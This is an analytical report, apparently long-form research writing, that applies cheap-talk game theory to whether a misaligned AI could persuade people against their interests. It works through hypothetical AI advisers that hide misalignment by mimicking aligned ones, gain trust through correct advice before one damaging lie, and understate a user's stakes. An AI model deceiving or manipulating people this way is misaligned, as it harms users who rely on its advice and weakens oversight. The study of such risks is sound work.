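# Would an audience know that a misaligned AI's interests differ from its own?

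## The argument that a biased speaker cannot persuade, and what it assumes

Cheap talk is communication that the speaker loses nothing by sending, that binds no one and that contains nothing the listener can verify. Much ordinary speech is cheap talk, such as a job applicant's account of her own diligence or a chatbot's advice on whether to remortgage a house. Since the early 1980s, game theorists have modelled how much a listener can learn from a speaker who stands to gain from what the listener does next. Their best-known result is that the speaker's words carry less information the further the two parties' interests diverge.

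That result seems to offer some comfort about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue different aims from the people they serve, whether or not anyone has noticed. A common fear is that such a system would talk people into things that harm them, such as handing over money or switching off a safeguard. But the theory suggests that people should pay little attention to a system whose interests conflict with theirs. The credibility argument, as this report calls it, is that a misaligned AI could not persuade people against their interests because they would discount what it says, giving it less weight because of what they believe about its interests.

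The argument's mathematics is sound. The problem is the standard model's assumption that the listener already knows how the speaker is biased.

### The Crawford–Sobel model

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends her a message. The receiver then chooses an action, which determines how well both of them fare. For example, a roofer has inspected a roof, and the homeowner must decide how much repair work to pay for based only on what he tells her.

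Write the state of the roof as a number ω between 0 (sound) and 1 (ruined), with every value equally likely. The homeowner chooses an action a on the same scale. In the simplest version of the model, which Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use to study language models in the sender's role, the two parties have these losses:

- receiver's loss = (a − ω)²
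- sender's loss = (a − ω − b)²

The homeowner does best when the repair exactly matches the damage, ω, and the roofer does best when it exceeds the damage by b. This b is the bias, the gap between the action the sender (the roofer) wants and the action that is best for the receiver (the homeowner). Each party's loss is the square of the gap between the actual repair and the one it prefers, so a big miss is much worse than a small one. Both parties know b and the odds on ω, but the homeowner doesn't know ω itself.

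Suppose she simply believed whatever number the roofer gave. With b = 0.04 and true damage of 0.50, he would say 0.54 and get exactly the job he wanted. A homeowner who knows b would then subtract 0.04 from every report, the roofer would start saying 0.58, and the numbers would drift upward until they meant nothing. The temptation is easiest to see on a coarse scale. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a graduate course at MIT, takes four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. If the receiver believed every report, a sender in state 0 could claim 1/4 and end up 1/16 away from its preferred action, where honesty would leave it 3/16 away. (With a small enough bias honesty does survive on this scale, because the smallest available lie overshoots. On a continuous scale there is always a smaller lie.)

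Vague messages can still be credible on a continuous scale. Suppose b = 0.12 and the roofer has only two messages, "light damage" for states below 0.26 and "heavy damage" for the rest. The homeowner responds to each with the midpoint of its interval, 0.13 or 0.63. If the damage is 0.20, the roofer would like a repair of 0.32. "Light" gets him 0.13, which is 0.19 too little, and "heavy" gets him 0.63, which is 0.31 too much. So he truthfully says "light", because the only lie available would get him a repair further from the one he wants.

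An arrangement like this, in which neither party could do better by changing course alone, is an equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender reveals only which interval the state lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) fixes incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still stands.

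The cutoffs follow from one condition. At the boundary between two neighbouring intervals the sender must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise it would gain by switching messages near the line. Call the boundary t, and let the interval below it have length ℓ₁ and the interval above it ℓ₂. The receiver's two actions are then t − ℓ₁/2 and t + ℓ₂/2, and the sender's ideal action is t + b. Indifference means that t + b lies exactly halfway between the two actions, which works out as

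ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before it, so the roofer's messages get vaguer as the damage gets worse, which is the direction in which he would like to exaggerate. With N intervals the lengths have to add up to 1, and this fixes the length of the first one at (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N. An equilibrium with N intervals exists only if that length is above zero. The largest possible N is therefore

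the smallest whole number not below −1/2 + 1/2·√(1 + 2/b).

For b = 0.04, the square root is √51, or about 7.14. Halving that and subtracting one half gives 3.07, which rounds up to four intervals. For b = 0.12, the same steps give 1.60, which rounds up to two. For b = 0.25, the square root is exactly 3 and the formula gives one interval. A second interval would have to be 4 × 0.25 = 1 longer than the first, which would leave no room for the first.

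| Bias b | Most intervals | Their lengths | Receiver's actions | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.013 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.13, 0.63 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

The last row shows babbling, an outcome in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. The homeowner orders half a repair whatever the roofer tells her, and her average loss is 1/12, the same as if he had said nothing. Any bias above 0.25 has the same result.

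Babbling is also possible when the bias is small. If the homeowner ignores everything the roofer says, he has no reason to say anything meaningful, and if he says nothing meaningful, she is right to ignore him. The formula therefore gives the maximum amount of communication possible, which people may not reach. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that both parties would choose the equilibrium with the most intervals if they had to choose before the sender learned the state, and that the receiver does better in that equilibrium as their preferences become more similar.

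The sender gains nothing from its bias. Wolitzky points out that with quadratic losses, the sender's average loss in any equilibrium equals the receiver's plus b². The homeowner always picks the average damage consistent with the message, so her average repair across all roofs is 0.5, which is also the average damage. The roofer has made her spending less accurate without raising it. This is more reassuring than the usual summary that biased speakers lose influence, because it means that a receiver who understands the sender may stay uninformed but cannot be pushed, on average, in the sender's direction.

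### The credibility argument, step by step

Applied to AI, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. What an AI system tells people is cheap talk.
2. A misaligned AI has a large bias: the actions it wants from people lie far from the actions that are best for them.
3. The receiver knows b. People know how large the AI's bias is and which way it points. (This is the premise under examination.)
4. People work out what each message is worth from a sender with that bias, and act accordingly.
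5. When the bias is large, the only equilibrium is babbling.
6. Therefore a misaligned AI cannot persuade people to act against their interests.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. It is reconstructed here from economic theory and looser claims that people make about AI and persuasion. The nearest formal work is *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026). In its model, a misaligned AI sees a string of bits that a human has to guess. The human wants to guess correctly, while the AI wants the human to guess 1 as often as possible. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the AI uses the signalling strategy that suits it best, the human's expected score is at most one and a half times what it would be without help. But this is a model of Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits in advance to a rule for choosing its signals and the receiver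 knows the rule. An AI adviser speaks after seeing the facts and cannot bind itself to such a rule, which is why Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat cheap talk as the better model of AI advice. In both models, the human starts out knowing a good deal about the sender.

Several of the other premises can also fail. The first fails whenever an AI offers something the listener can check, such as a mathematical proof or a program that runs. The fifth holds for a single scale like the roof's, but Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that it can fail when there is more than one thing to talk about. In a simple case of theirs, described by Wolitzky, a seller has two goods and a buyer will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale and does not care which good it is, and the buyer knows this. If the seller says which good is better for the buyer, the buyer can believe it, and the chance of a sale rises from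 1/2 to 2/3. The seller is strongly biased and still persuades the buyer openly, which contradicts the fifth premise. But the conclusion is largely intact, because the buyer gains too and nobody has acted against their own interest.

Laboratory evidence from a similar game supports the same conclusion. Chung and Harbaugh had experts recommend one of two actions to a decision maker, who could also decline both. When decision makers knew that the expert was biased towards one action, as a salesperson earning a higher commission on it would be, they discounted a recommendation for it only partly, and they declined both actions more often.

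The argument depends much more on the third premise. If the roofer has a bias of 0.5, a homeowner who knows this ignores him and always orders half a repair, for an average loss of 1/12. A homeowner who thinks he is unbiased believes his reports, so he adds 0.5 to each one, or says 1 when the sum would exceed 1. Her average loss is 1/6, twice what it would be if she ignored him. The roofer has the same motives in both cases, and misreporting is equally easy for him. The second homeowner may reason flawlessly from her false belief about his bias.

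Misplaced trust does less harm when the bias is small. At b = 0.04, the trusting homeowner loses only about 0.0016 on average, less than the 0.013 that the well-informed one loses because the advice is vague. The credibility argument is about large biases, where misplaced trust does more harm.

The model requires more than premise 3 states. The bias must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Economists treat this as a modelling choice and sometimes drop it. In *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, Thordal-Le Quement studies a receiver who consults one expert after another. Each expert is either unbiased or wants the highest action possible. The receiver cannot observe which, so the biased experts mimic the unbiased ones.

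In everyday cases, listeners can usually infer a speaker's bias from their role. For example, everybody knows that roofers sell repairs. An AI assistant's role is to help its user, so the role doesn't reveal any other aim the system may have. The definition of misalignment also covers cases that nobody has noticed, not even the system's developers, and premise 3 is false in those cases.

### Who holds views close to it

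The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, which people can and should keep under control. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, particularly if the trained humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about forecasting geopolitical events. The prediction about persuasion matters to their argument because they think advanced AI will be much easier to control if worries about superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded.

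Their main reason is that in some tasks, they think, unavoidable error is high and people already perform close to the limit, which leaves little room for AI to do better. They also argue that subjects in tests of AI persuasion usually give up nothing, or something small such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity, so the tests are weak evidence about whether an AI could get someone to do something dangerous. Unlike the reasons given by cheap-talk theory, these do not depend on what the audience knows about the speaker's aims. The prediction could hold with audiences who know nothing of the speaker's bias, b, and fail with audiences who know it exactly. The prediction is also only about how AI compares with people, and human swindlers do talk people out of their savings. An AI that merely matched the best of them, in millions of conversations at once, would be consistent with the prediction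 but would refute the credibility argument.

The ceiling now looks doubtful for persuasion in general. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems and human persuaders argued for positions on British policy. The strongest human group in the first experiment was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. They moved attitudes 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems beat them by a further 4.6 points. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

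When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human writing speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching. Its advantage seems to have come from speed and volume of information, which is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas. Still, the experiments measured opinions and donations, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already set charity aside as something people often do willingly. The experiments do not show whether AI can persuade people to act against their own self-interest. They do undermine the idea that skilled humans are already about as persuasive as anyone could be.

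Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS and the author of *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), comes closer to the credibility argument. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argues from evolution that communication lasts only if senders and receivers both benefit from it on average. If messages mostly harmed receivers, receivers would evolve to stop listening. He concludes that humans, who rely on communication for nearly everything, must be reasonably good at sorting helpful messages from harmful ones. He calls the mechanisms that do this "open vigilance".

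The most basic check is for plausibility. People compare a claim with what they already believe and tend to reject it if the two clash. A claim that clashes can still get through if it comes with a good enough argument or from a source the listener trusts. That trust depends on the speaker's competence and incentives. Mercier would not believe his brother's advice to fold in a game of poker, because his brother would gain from misleading him. Similarly, advertisements persuade poorly because people tend to suspect a conflict of interest. Asked whether AI will make public discussion worse, Mercier answers, "I don't think we should worry", and adds that he does not know much about language models.

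His remark about poker restates premises 3 and 4 informally, and it depends entirely on the listener seeing the speaker's incentives, which the rules of poker make obvious. Plausibility checking works even when the listener has no idea what the speaker wants, but it catches only claims that conflict with something the listener already believes. People often consult an AI on subjects about which they have few beliefs, so a bad answer may not conflict with any of them. Arguments can also persuade a listener to accept a claim that fails this check, even without much trust in the speaker, and the debating experiments suggest that AI is good at supplying them.

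Mercier is calm about AI mostly for a separate reason, which is that attention is scarce. There is already more text on any topic than anyone will read, so another thousand articles change little, and even a brilliantly persuasive book would find few readers. This is a fair reply to worries about floods of propaganda, but it is weaker for chatbots, because users start those conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of weekly users of general-purpose chatbots in the hundreds of millions. Mercier grants that any gain in persuasion would probably come from tailoring arguments to the individual. He also thinks that opinions can shift through a real discussion with "someone who you have no reason to distrust", but he doubts that anyone could arrange such discussions on a large scale.

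The interview does offer material for a version of the credibility argument that assumes less about the audience. Mercier thinks people err towards trusting too little, and he agrees with his interviewer that people stop changing their minds when they have no credible source to rely on. If so, an audience would not have to know b, because general wariness would be enough to protect it, though it would also ignore a lot of good advice. But something has to trigger that wariness, and Mercier himself says people relax it for sources that have shown competence and have a reputable name behind them. A misaligned assistant could have both, and the company vouching for it could be doing so in good faith.

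## What the audience must know, and how widely

"Knowing the sender's bias" can mean several things. A homeowner might know:

- that the roofer has some bias
- that he wants too much repair and not too little
- that he wants 0.12 too much
- that he knows she knows this
- that her neighbours, who hire the same roofer, know it too, and know it of one another

Crawford and Sobel's model assumes everything on the list except the last item, which doesn't arise because the model has only one receiver. An AI adviser may have millions. How much of the list must hold for the credibility argument to work depends on what the receivers are supposed to do. One person deciding whether to follow advice needs much less of it than a group deciding whether to get rid of the adviser.

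### What one listener needs

A homeowner who believes the roofer's bias is 0.5 can ignore him, whether or not he has noticed her distrust and whatever her neighbours think of him. She doesn't need to know which way he is biased, and her belief doesn't have to be true. If he is honest, she misses good advice, but he cannot push her in any direction.

Correcting for a smaller bias is worthwhile but takes more knowledge. Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the roofer thinks the homeowner will believe whatever he tells her. He adds 0.12 to every figure. If she realises this, she subtracts 0.12 and learns the exact damage, except on the worst roofs, where the scale ends before he can add the full 0.12. Her average loss is about 0.0001. She does much better if he doesn't know she distrusts him, because when both of them know that she knows his bias, her loss is 0.035 even in the best equilibrium.

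But she has to be right about what he expects. If he has guessed that she subtracts 0.12, he will add 0.24 and still get exactly the repair he wants after her correction. A listener needs a belief about the sender's beliefs as well as his bias to correct a message precisely, but only a belief about his bias to ignore it. Ignoring the sender is the sensible response when the bias is large, so a lone listener needs to know fairly little for the credibility argument to hold.

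### Common knowledge

People who have to act together need to know something about what the others know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student already knows that the instructor will be late. The students have mutual knowledge, which means only that each of them knows, and each may think she is the only one. If a student then says aloud that the instructor told him about the delay, the lateness becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

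A group has first-level knowledge of a fact if everyone in it knows the fact, second-level knowledge if everyone in it knows that everyone in it knows the fact, and so on. The group has common knowledge of the fact if it has every level of knowledge.

Nobody can think through infinitely many levels, and common knowledge doesn't require it on the account of the philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full analysis of the idea in *Convention* (1969). He held that common knowledge usually rests on something public, like the student's announcement. Each person can tell from the announcement that the instructor will be late and that everyone else heard it too, and each knows that the others reason as she does. People then have reason to believe the higher levels, whether or not they ever think about them.

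Under the economist Robert Aumann's 1976 definition, a fact is common knowledge in a group only if it holds in every state of the world that can be reached from the actual one through a series of steps. Each step moves to a state that someone in the group could not tell apart from the previous one, and different steps can involve different people. For example, if two users have each read, alone, that an AI assistant is biased, the first cannot rule out that the second missed the article. If the second had missed it, they could not rule out that the assistant is unbiased. Two steps therefore lead to a state with no bias, so the bias is not common knowledge.

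### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, gave an example where a large number of levels works much less well than all of them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two friends, Lizzi and Joanna, want to have dinner wherever their favourite chef is working that night. He is at branch A of a restaurant with probability 0.51 and at branch B with probability 0.49. Meeting at the right branch is worth 2 to each friend. Meeting at the wrong branch or going to A alone is worth 0, and going to B alone is worth −4 because of a very high parking fee.

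Only Lizzi learns where the chef is. If he is at B, she emails Joanna. Joanna's computer automatically confirms receipt, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. If ε is 1%, the computers send a hundred messages on average, and each one that arrives adds to what the friends know about each other's knowledge.

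Even so, the only rational choice for both friends is always to go to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* begins with these same probabilities and works up from the shortest exchange to longer ones.

1. If the chef is at A, Lizzi sends nothing and goes to A.
2. Suppose Joanna has received nothing. Either the chef is at A (probability 0.51) or he is at B and Lizzi's email got lost (0.49ε). It is much likelier that he is at A, so Joanna goes to A.
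3. Suppose Lizzi has sent an email and received no confirmation. Either the email got lost (ε) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost ((1 − ε)ε). The email is slightly more likely to have been the one that got lost, in which case Joanna is going to A. If Lizzi went to B, she could therefore expect less than ½ × 2 − ½ × 4 = −1. Going to A is worth 0, so she goes there, although she knows that the chef is at B.
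4. Suppose Joanna has received one email and nothing since. It is more likely than not that her confirmation got lost, which would leave Lizzi in the position just described and on her way to A. So Joanna goes to A.

The same reasoning applies however many messages get through. Rubinstein thought this paradoxical, because one would expect real people who had exchanged seventeen messages to go to B. The result requires that each friend's choice depend on what the other will do, and that acting alone carry a heavy penalty. People who want to withdraw an AI system together may well be in that position, but someone deciding alone whether to believe a chatbot is not.

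### Officials who distrust the same adviser

A hypothetical ministry uses an AI adviser. Four of its officials have each privately concluded that the system is biased, and each ignores it in her own work. The ministry will withdraw the system if at least three of them sign an objection. Signing is worth 1 to an official if the objection succeeds and −4 if it fails, while staying silent is worth 0. An official will therefore sign only if she is more than 80% sure that at least two others will.

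But each has heard her colleagues cite the system's reports in meetings, and thinks each colleague has only a 20% chance of distrusting it. Even if everyone who distrusted it were certain to sign, she would put the chance of two or more colleagues signing at about 10%, so nobody signs. The adviser has persuaded none of the four, as the credibility argument predicts, but it stays in the ministry.

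Talking in private may not solve the problem. Suppose the officials, Anna, Beth, Carla and Dina, sit around a table in that order, and each confides in the two colleagues beside her but not in the one opposite. Each now knows that at least three of them distrust the system, and three signatures are enough to have it withdrawn. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a model by Michael Chwe in which people arranged like this still do nothing if each will act only when she is sure that enough others will. Anna knows about Beth and Dina but not about Carla. If Carla trusted the system, Beth would know of only one ally, Anna, and would not sign. Anna therefore can't be sure that Beth will sign, and the same reasoning applies to every pair of neighbours. If Anna, Beth and Carla had all confided in one another, their distrust would be common knowledge among the three of them and they could sign.

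Larger meetings can fail too if every meeting is missing someone. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the electronic mail game, extends Rubinstein's conclusion to groups of more than two people who meet publicly but never all at once.

### Predicting what sender and receiver will do

Common knowledge also matters to the fifth step of the credibility argument, which says that with a large bias the only equilibrium is babbling. That predicts people's behaviour only if they reach an equilibrium. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) proved that two players' expectations can form an equilibrium without common knowledge, which game theorists had often suggested was necessary. They do so if each player knows both players' payoffs, what the other expects and that the other is rational. With three or more players, the expectations must be common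 knowledge, and any differences between the players' beliefs must come only from differences in their information.

The condition is thus easier to meet when one person talks to one AI, but it is still strict. The user would have to know what the system expects her to do with its advice, and the system would have to know how she expects it to speak.

Small mistakes about such things can have large effects, even between parties who want the same outcome. *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication* (Miura and Yamashita, 2018), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, begins with a letter of recommendation that calls a candidate "very good". An employer who thinks the writer is sincere takes this at face value, and a more suspicious employer discounts it. Miura and Yamashita call this divergent interpretation. Writers also differ in how they expect employers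 to read them, which is divergent prediction. A sincere writer who expects employers to discount the praise may write "extremely good" to convey "very good", and such exaggeration gives employers a reason to discount letters further.

Their model uses the same losses as the roof example, but the state can be any number. It is common knowledge that the bias lies between −ε and ε, where ε can be as small as one likes, but the exact bias is not common knowledge. With ε = 0.01, the spiral goes like this:

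- A receiver who is sure that there is no bias takes messages at face value.
- A sender with a bias of 0.01 who expects such a receiver adds 0.01 to the truth.
- A receiver who expects that sender subtracts 0.01.
- A sender with a bias of 0.01 who expects her to subtract 0.01 adds 0.02, a receiver who expects this subtracts 0.02, and so on.

After fifty rounds the receiver subtracts 0.5. Suppose an unbiased sender wrongly thinks he is facing that receiver, but his actual receiver takes messages at face value. He adds 0.5 to offset the subtraction he expects, and she acts on a number that is 0.5 too high. The number of rounds has no limit, so any action can follow any state. In one respect this is worse than babbling, because receivers still act on the messages instead of protecting themselves by ignoring them.

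Uncertainty about the bias does not have this effect by itself. Miura and Yamashita prove that the errors stay bounded if either divergent interpretation or divergent prediction is absent, and that under some technical conditions the errors are small on average when ε is small. Neither divergence arises if the two parties start with the same probabilities for the state and the bias and have nothing else to disagree about.

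To show that the spiral doesn't rely on people being systematically wrong about each other, Miura and Yamashita also build a case where everyone's beliefs, including beliefs about the other party's beliefs, come from one shared set of starting probabilities. With ε = 0.1, a receiver who takes messages at face value meets a biased sender only once in a thousand encounters, but the resulting errors can be as large as 90.

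These results show that beliefs with such consequences are possible, but not whether anyone holds them. The main result also assumes that the parties would communicate perfectly if both were sure there was no bias. In a related model by Blume (2018), of uncertainty about which messages a sender can use, small doubts do little harm. Miura and Yamashita's model does not cover large conflicts of interest, which are the credibility argument's main concern. Their results are a stronger objection to the idea, in the argument's fourth step, that people can work out what each message is worth, because to do that precisely people need to know what the sender thinks of them as well as what the sender wants.

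### A fairer premise

The public's lack of common knowledge of an AI's bias is not enough reason to reject the credibility argument. The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that people never have common knowledge of anything. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, two people look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Each allows that it might look 1 cm shorter to the other, who would in turn allow for another centimetre, and so on in a chain that reaches 100 cm. So it is not even common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Immerman replies that people can often rule out some of the heights in between, which breaks the chain.

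Paternotte argues in *Being realistic about common knowledge* that every existing account of common knowledge is either too strong for people with limited minds or too weak to describe the state they are in. His own version is equivalent to a kind of shared belief that allows for doubt. People discount what roofers and car dealers tell them without settling which account is right, and they could discount an AI's advice in the same way.

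Joint action often needs less than common knowledge too. The game theorists Monderer and Samet studied a weaker condition called common p-belief, in which everyone thinks a fact has at least probability p, everyone thinks there is at least probability p that everyone thinks so, and so on. This can be enough for joint action if p is high enough. Suppose Lizzi sends Joanna a single email and their computers send no confirmations. If Joanna goes to B whenever the email arrives, going there is worth 2(1 − ε) − 4ε to Lizzi. This is above zero as long as fewer than a third of emails get lost, so both friends can go to B. The confirmations had prevented this because a missing one gave each friend a new reason for doubt.

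The same approach could work for the officials. Suppose someone sends all four a memo revealing that they all distrust the adviser, and each has a 95% chance of reading it. An official who has read it can be about 99% sure that at least two of the others have too, so it makes sense for her to sign if she expects other readers to do so.

The credibility argument can therefore replace its third premise with a weaker one:

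3*. When people act on a misaligned AI's advice, most of them think it likely that the system is biased, and they are roughly right about the direction and size of the bias.

This does not require that anyone be certain, that the AI know people suspect it, or that people know of one another's suspicions. Someone who also expects the public to get such a system withdrawn must assume that enough people think it likely that enough others share their distrust. Premise 3* concerns what people believe about the AI systems they use, and it can fail at the first item on the homeowner's list if they don't seriously doubt that the system is aligned.

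## Concealed misalignment in a single exchange

How much people must doubt an AI to protect themselves depends on what they risk by following its advice. Economists can work this out with a model in which the sender may be aligned or misaligned and the receiver doesn't know which, instead of one in which everyone knows the sender's bias. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studied receivers in this position, mainly to explain how people gain a reputation for reliability and when they benefit from exploiting it. Models still commonly start with a known bias. For example, *Truth and Deception* (2026) makes the sender's misalignment common knowledge in its main model and adds uncertainty about the sender's benefit only in an extension, where that uncertainty leaves receivers knowing less.

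### Two possible senders

Suppose a shop owner is deciding whether to take over the lease next door. She thinks the lease is equally likely to be good, earning her £10,000, or bad, costing her £80,000. Without advice, she would turn it down. She asks an AI that knows which it is. An aligned AI tells her the truth, but a misaligned one wants her to sign either way, so it always says "good". She consults the AI once and can't test it first. Her trust level μ, the probability she gives to the AI being aligned, is 0.9.

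In 100 such consultations, about 50 concern good leases, and the AI says "good" in all of them, whether or not it is aligned. The other 50 concern bad leases. An aligned AI warns her in 45 of these, and a misaligned AI says "good" in the other 5. The lease is good in 50 of the 55 cases where the AI says so, so the odds that it is good are 10 to 1. Ten gains of £10,000 outweigh one loss of £80,000, so she signs.

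In general, the odds that the lease is good once the AI has said "good" are 1 to (1 − μ). Signing makes sense if the gain is at least (1 − μ) times the loss, or in other words if

loss ÷ gain ≤ 1/(1 − μ).

| Trust level μ | Chance the lease is bad after "good" | Largest loss worth risking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 × the gain |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2 × the gain |
| 0.9 | 9% | 10 × the gain |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 × the gain |

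At μ = 0 the AI has no influence, because the owner would sign a lease whose possible loss is no larger than its possible gain even without asking anyone. The credibility argument describes this case. At μ = 0.9 she accepts a lease she would otherwise have refused. If the AI is in fact misaligned, its "good" carries no information, and she loses £35,000 on average, the same as if she had signed without asking.

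She has reasoned correctly. If she followed the same policy with many unrelated advisers, nine in ten of them honest, she would come out £1,000 ahead per consultation on average. But the customers of a single AI system can't spread their risk this way. If the system is misaligned, it is misaligned for all of them, and everyone with a bad lease signs it.

### Pooling

When the lease is bad, the misaligned AI says what an aligned AI would have said about a good one. This is called pooling. Aligned and misaligned senders say the same things, so the owner can't tell from the message which kind of AI sent it. The owner believes the misaligned AI only because it might be an aligned one. The decision makers in Chung and Harbaugh's experiment could discount a recommendation because they knew which action the expert was biased towards, but the shop owner has only a one-in-ten suspicion that the AI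 is misaligned.

Hearing "good" raises the chance that she is dealing with a misaligned AI from 10% to 18%, because a misaligned AI says it twice as often as an aligned one. The odds of 10 to 1 already account for this, so the higher chance is no reason to refuse to sign.

If an owner takes the largest risk her trust justifies, making misaligned systems rarer leaves her average loss to them unchanged, because each loss grows in proportion. At μ = 0.9, she will lose ten times the possible gain in one consultation out of 20, and at μ = 0.99, she will lose a hundred times the gain in one out of 200.

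The owner could ask the AI whether it is aligned, but an aligned AI and a misaligned one would both say yes. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a model in which one party tries to reassure another. Every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate more, so messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff carry no information about its type. Messages become partly informative if sending them directly lowers the types' payoffs by even slightly different amounts. An AI's advice about a lease can be informative without any such direct effect, because only a misaligned AI wants the owner to sign a bad lease.

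Uncertainty about the sender's motives can also destroy credibility. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's result concerns senders who, like the seller with two goods, want the same thing whatever the facts are. *The (non-)robustness of influential cheap talk equilibria* (Diehl and Kuzmics, 2013) proves that any small uncertainty about such a sender's preferences makes the sender's messages uninformative. The seller was believable because he didn't care which good the buyer chose. If he might slightly prefer to sell one of them, he will recommend that one regardless of which is better, and the buyer learns nothing. In that model, no type of seller shares the buyer's interests. A misaligned AI benefits from uncertainty only if people think it might share their interests.

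### A limit on stakes

With two possible senders, and good and bad equally likely, the credibility argument's conclusion becomes that a misaligned AI cannot persuade a careful receiver to risk more than 1/(1 − μ) times what she stands to gain, where μ is her probability that the AI is aligned. If she thinks the AI is probably misaligned, as premise 3* requires, the limit is below 2 and she is nearly as safe as the original argument implied. If she is 99% sure that it is aligned, the limit is 100, which allows a great deal of harm.

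The limit is tighter for unlikely claims. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* discusses whether a busy politician would spot an AI's one lie, that his longtime adviser is secretly undermining him, among much surprisingly correct advice. Suppose he initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the adviser is disloyal, and he is 99% sure that the AI is aligned. After the accusation, the chance of disloyalty is only about 50%, so he should dismiss the adviser only if dismissing a loyal one would harm him no more than dismissing a disloyal one would help him. This is Mercier's plausibility check in numerical form, and it protects the politician well as long as his trust in the AI stays at 99%. But each piece of correct advice may raise that trust, and at 99.9% the chance of disloyalty after the accusation would be 91%.

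A limit on stakes also fits a result about handing decisions over to AI. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann (2026) finds that trusting an agent with whatever problem arises requires near-perfect alignment and complete trust in its knowledge. But trusting it with a particular kind of problem can be rational even if it is significantly misaligned, because its greater accuracy or reach may make up for the risk.

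### An AI that always says the opposite

The misaligned AI in the lease example sometimes tells the truth, because some leases are good. A more hostile one would always praise bad leases and warn the owner off good ones. The odds that a lease is good after the AI has said "good" are then μ to (1 − μ), and the limit on stakes is μ/(1 − μ). This limit is 9 at μ = 0.9 and 99 at μ = 0.99, and it is always one less than in the original example.

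The difference is bigger when trust is low. At μ = 0.5, the AI's messages carry no information. Below that, "good" would be evidence that the lease is bad, and the owner could profit by doing the opposite of what the AI advised. But a misaligned AI that foresaw this would lie less consistently, so she can't count on profiting this way.

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, analyse a receiver who wants the best guarantee she can get against any behaviour by a misaligned adviser. The adviser reports honestly with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. They assume that a misaligned adviser does as much damage as it can, though they present this as caution about an unknown threat and do not predict that AI systems will be hostile. If the receiver has only two options and no information of her own, she should generally either follow the adviser completely or ignore it. Write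 G for the average gain from one option over the other in the cases where it is better, and L for the average loss where it is worse, each weighted by how likely those cases are. She should follow the adviser if her trust is above

max(L, G)/(L + G).

For the lease, the threshold is 80/90, or about 0.89. The limit of μ/(1 − μ) gives the same answer. The threshold is never below one half.

With a wider range of choices, the best policy is to believe moderate reports and treat extreme ones as less extreme. In Dworczak and Smolin's example, a doctor combines her own examination of a patient with an AI's estimate of the chance that he is ill to decide whether to order more tests. Under their formula, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad and her trust is 0.9, she accepts estimates between 24% and 76%, and treats anything higher as 76% and anything lower as 24%. At a trust level of 0.99 the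 range is 8% to 92%, so she should still read a report of 99.9% as 92%. She never orders the tests on the AI's word alone. The AI can convey precise information in the middle of the scale but not at the extremes, whereas Crawford and Sobel's sender, whose bias is known, is vague throughout.

Advice can be worth taking even when the adviser is probably misaligned. Suppose a patient has one of ten equally likely illnesses and the AI knows which. A doctor who guesses will be right 10% of the time. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is honest, she does better by following it, even if it names a wrong illness whenever it is misaligned. Dworczak and Smolin prove that when the adviser's information is rich enough, the trust required can be as low as one divided by the number of possible states. Premise 3* is therefore not always enough to make people ignore a misaligned AI. Even when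 the AI is misaligned and the doctor thinks this is likely, she may still follow it to a wrong diagnosis.

### Understated stakes and divided requests

The shop owner knew how much she could lose. A misaligned AI could try to get around the limit by telling her that she has less to lose than she does.

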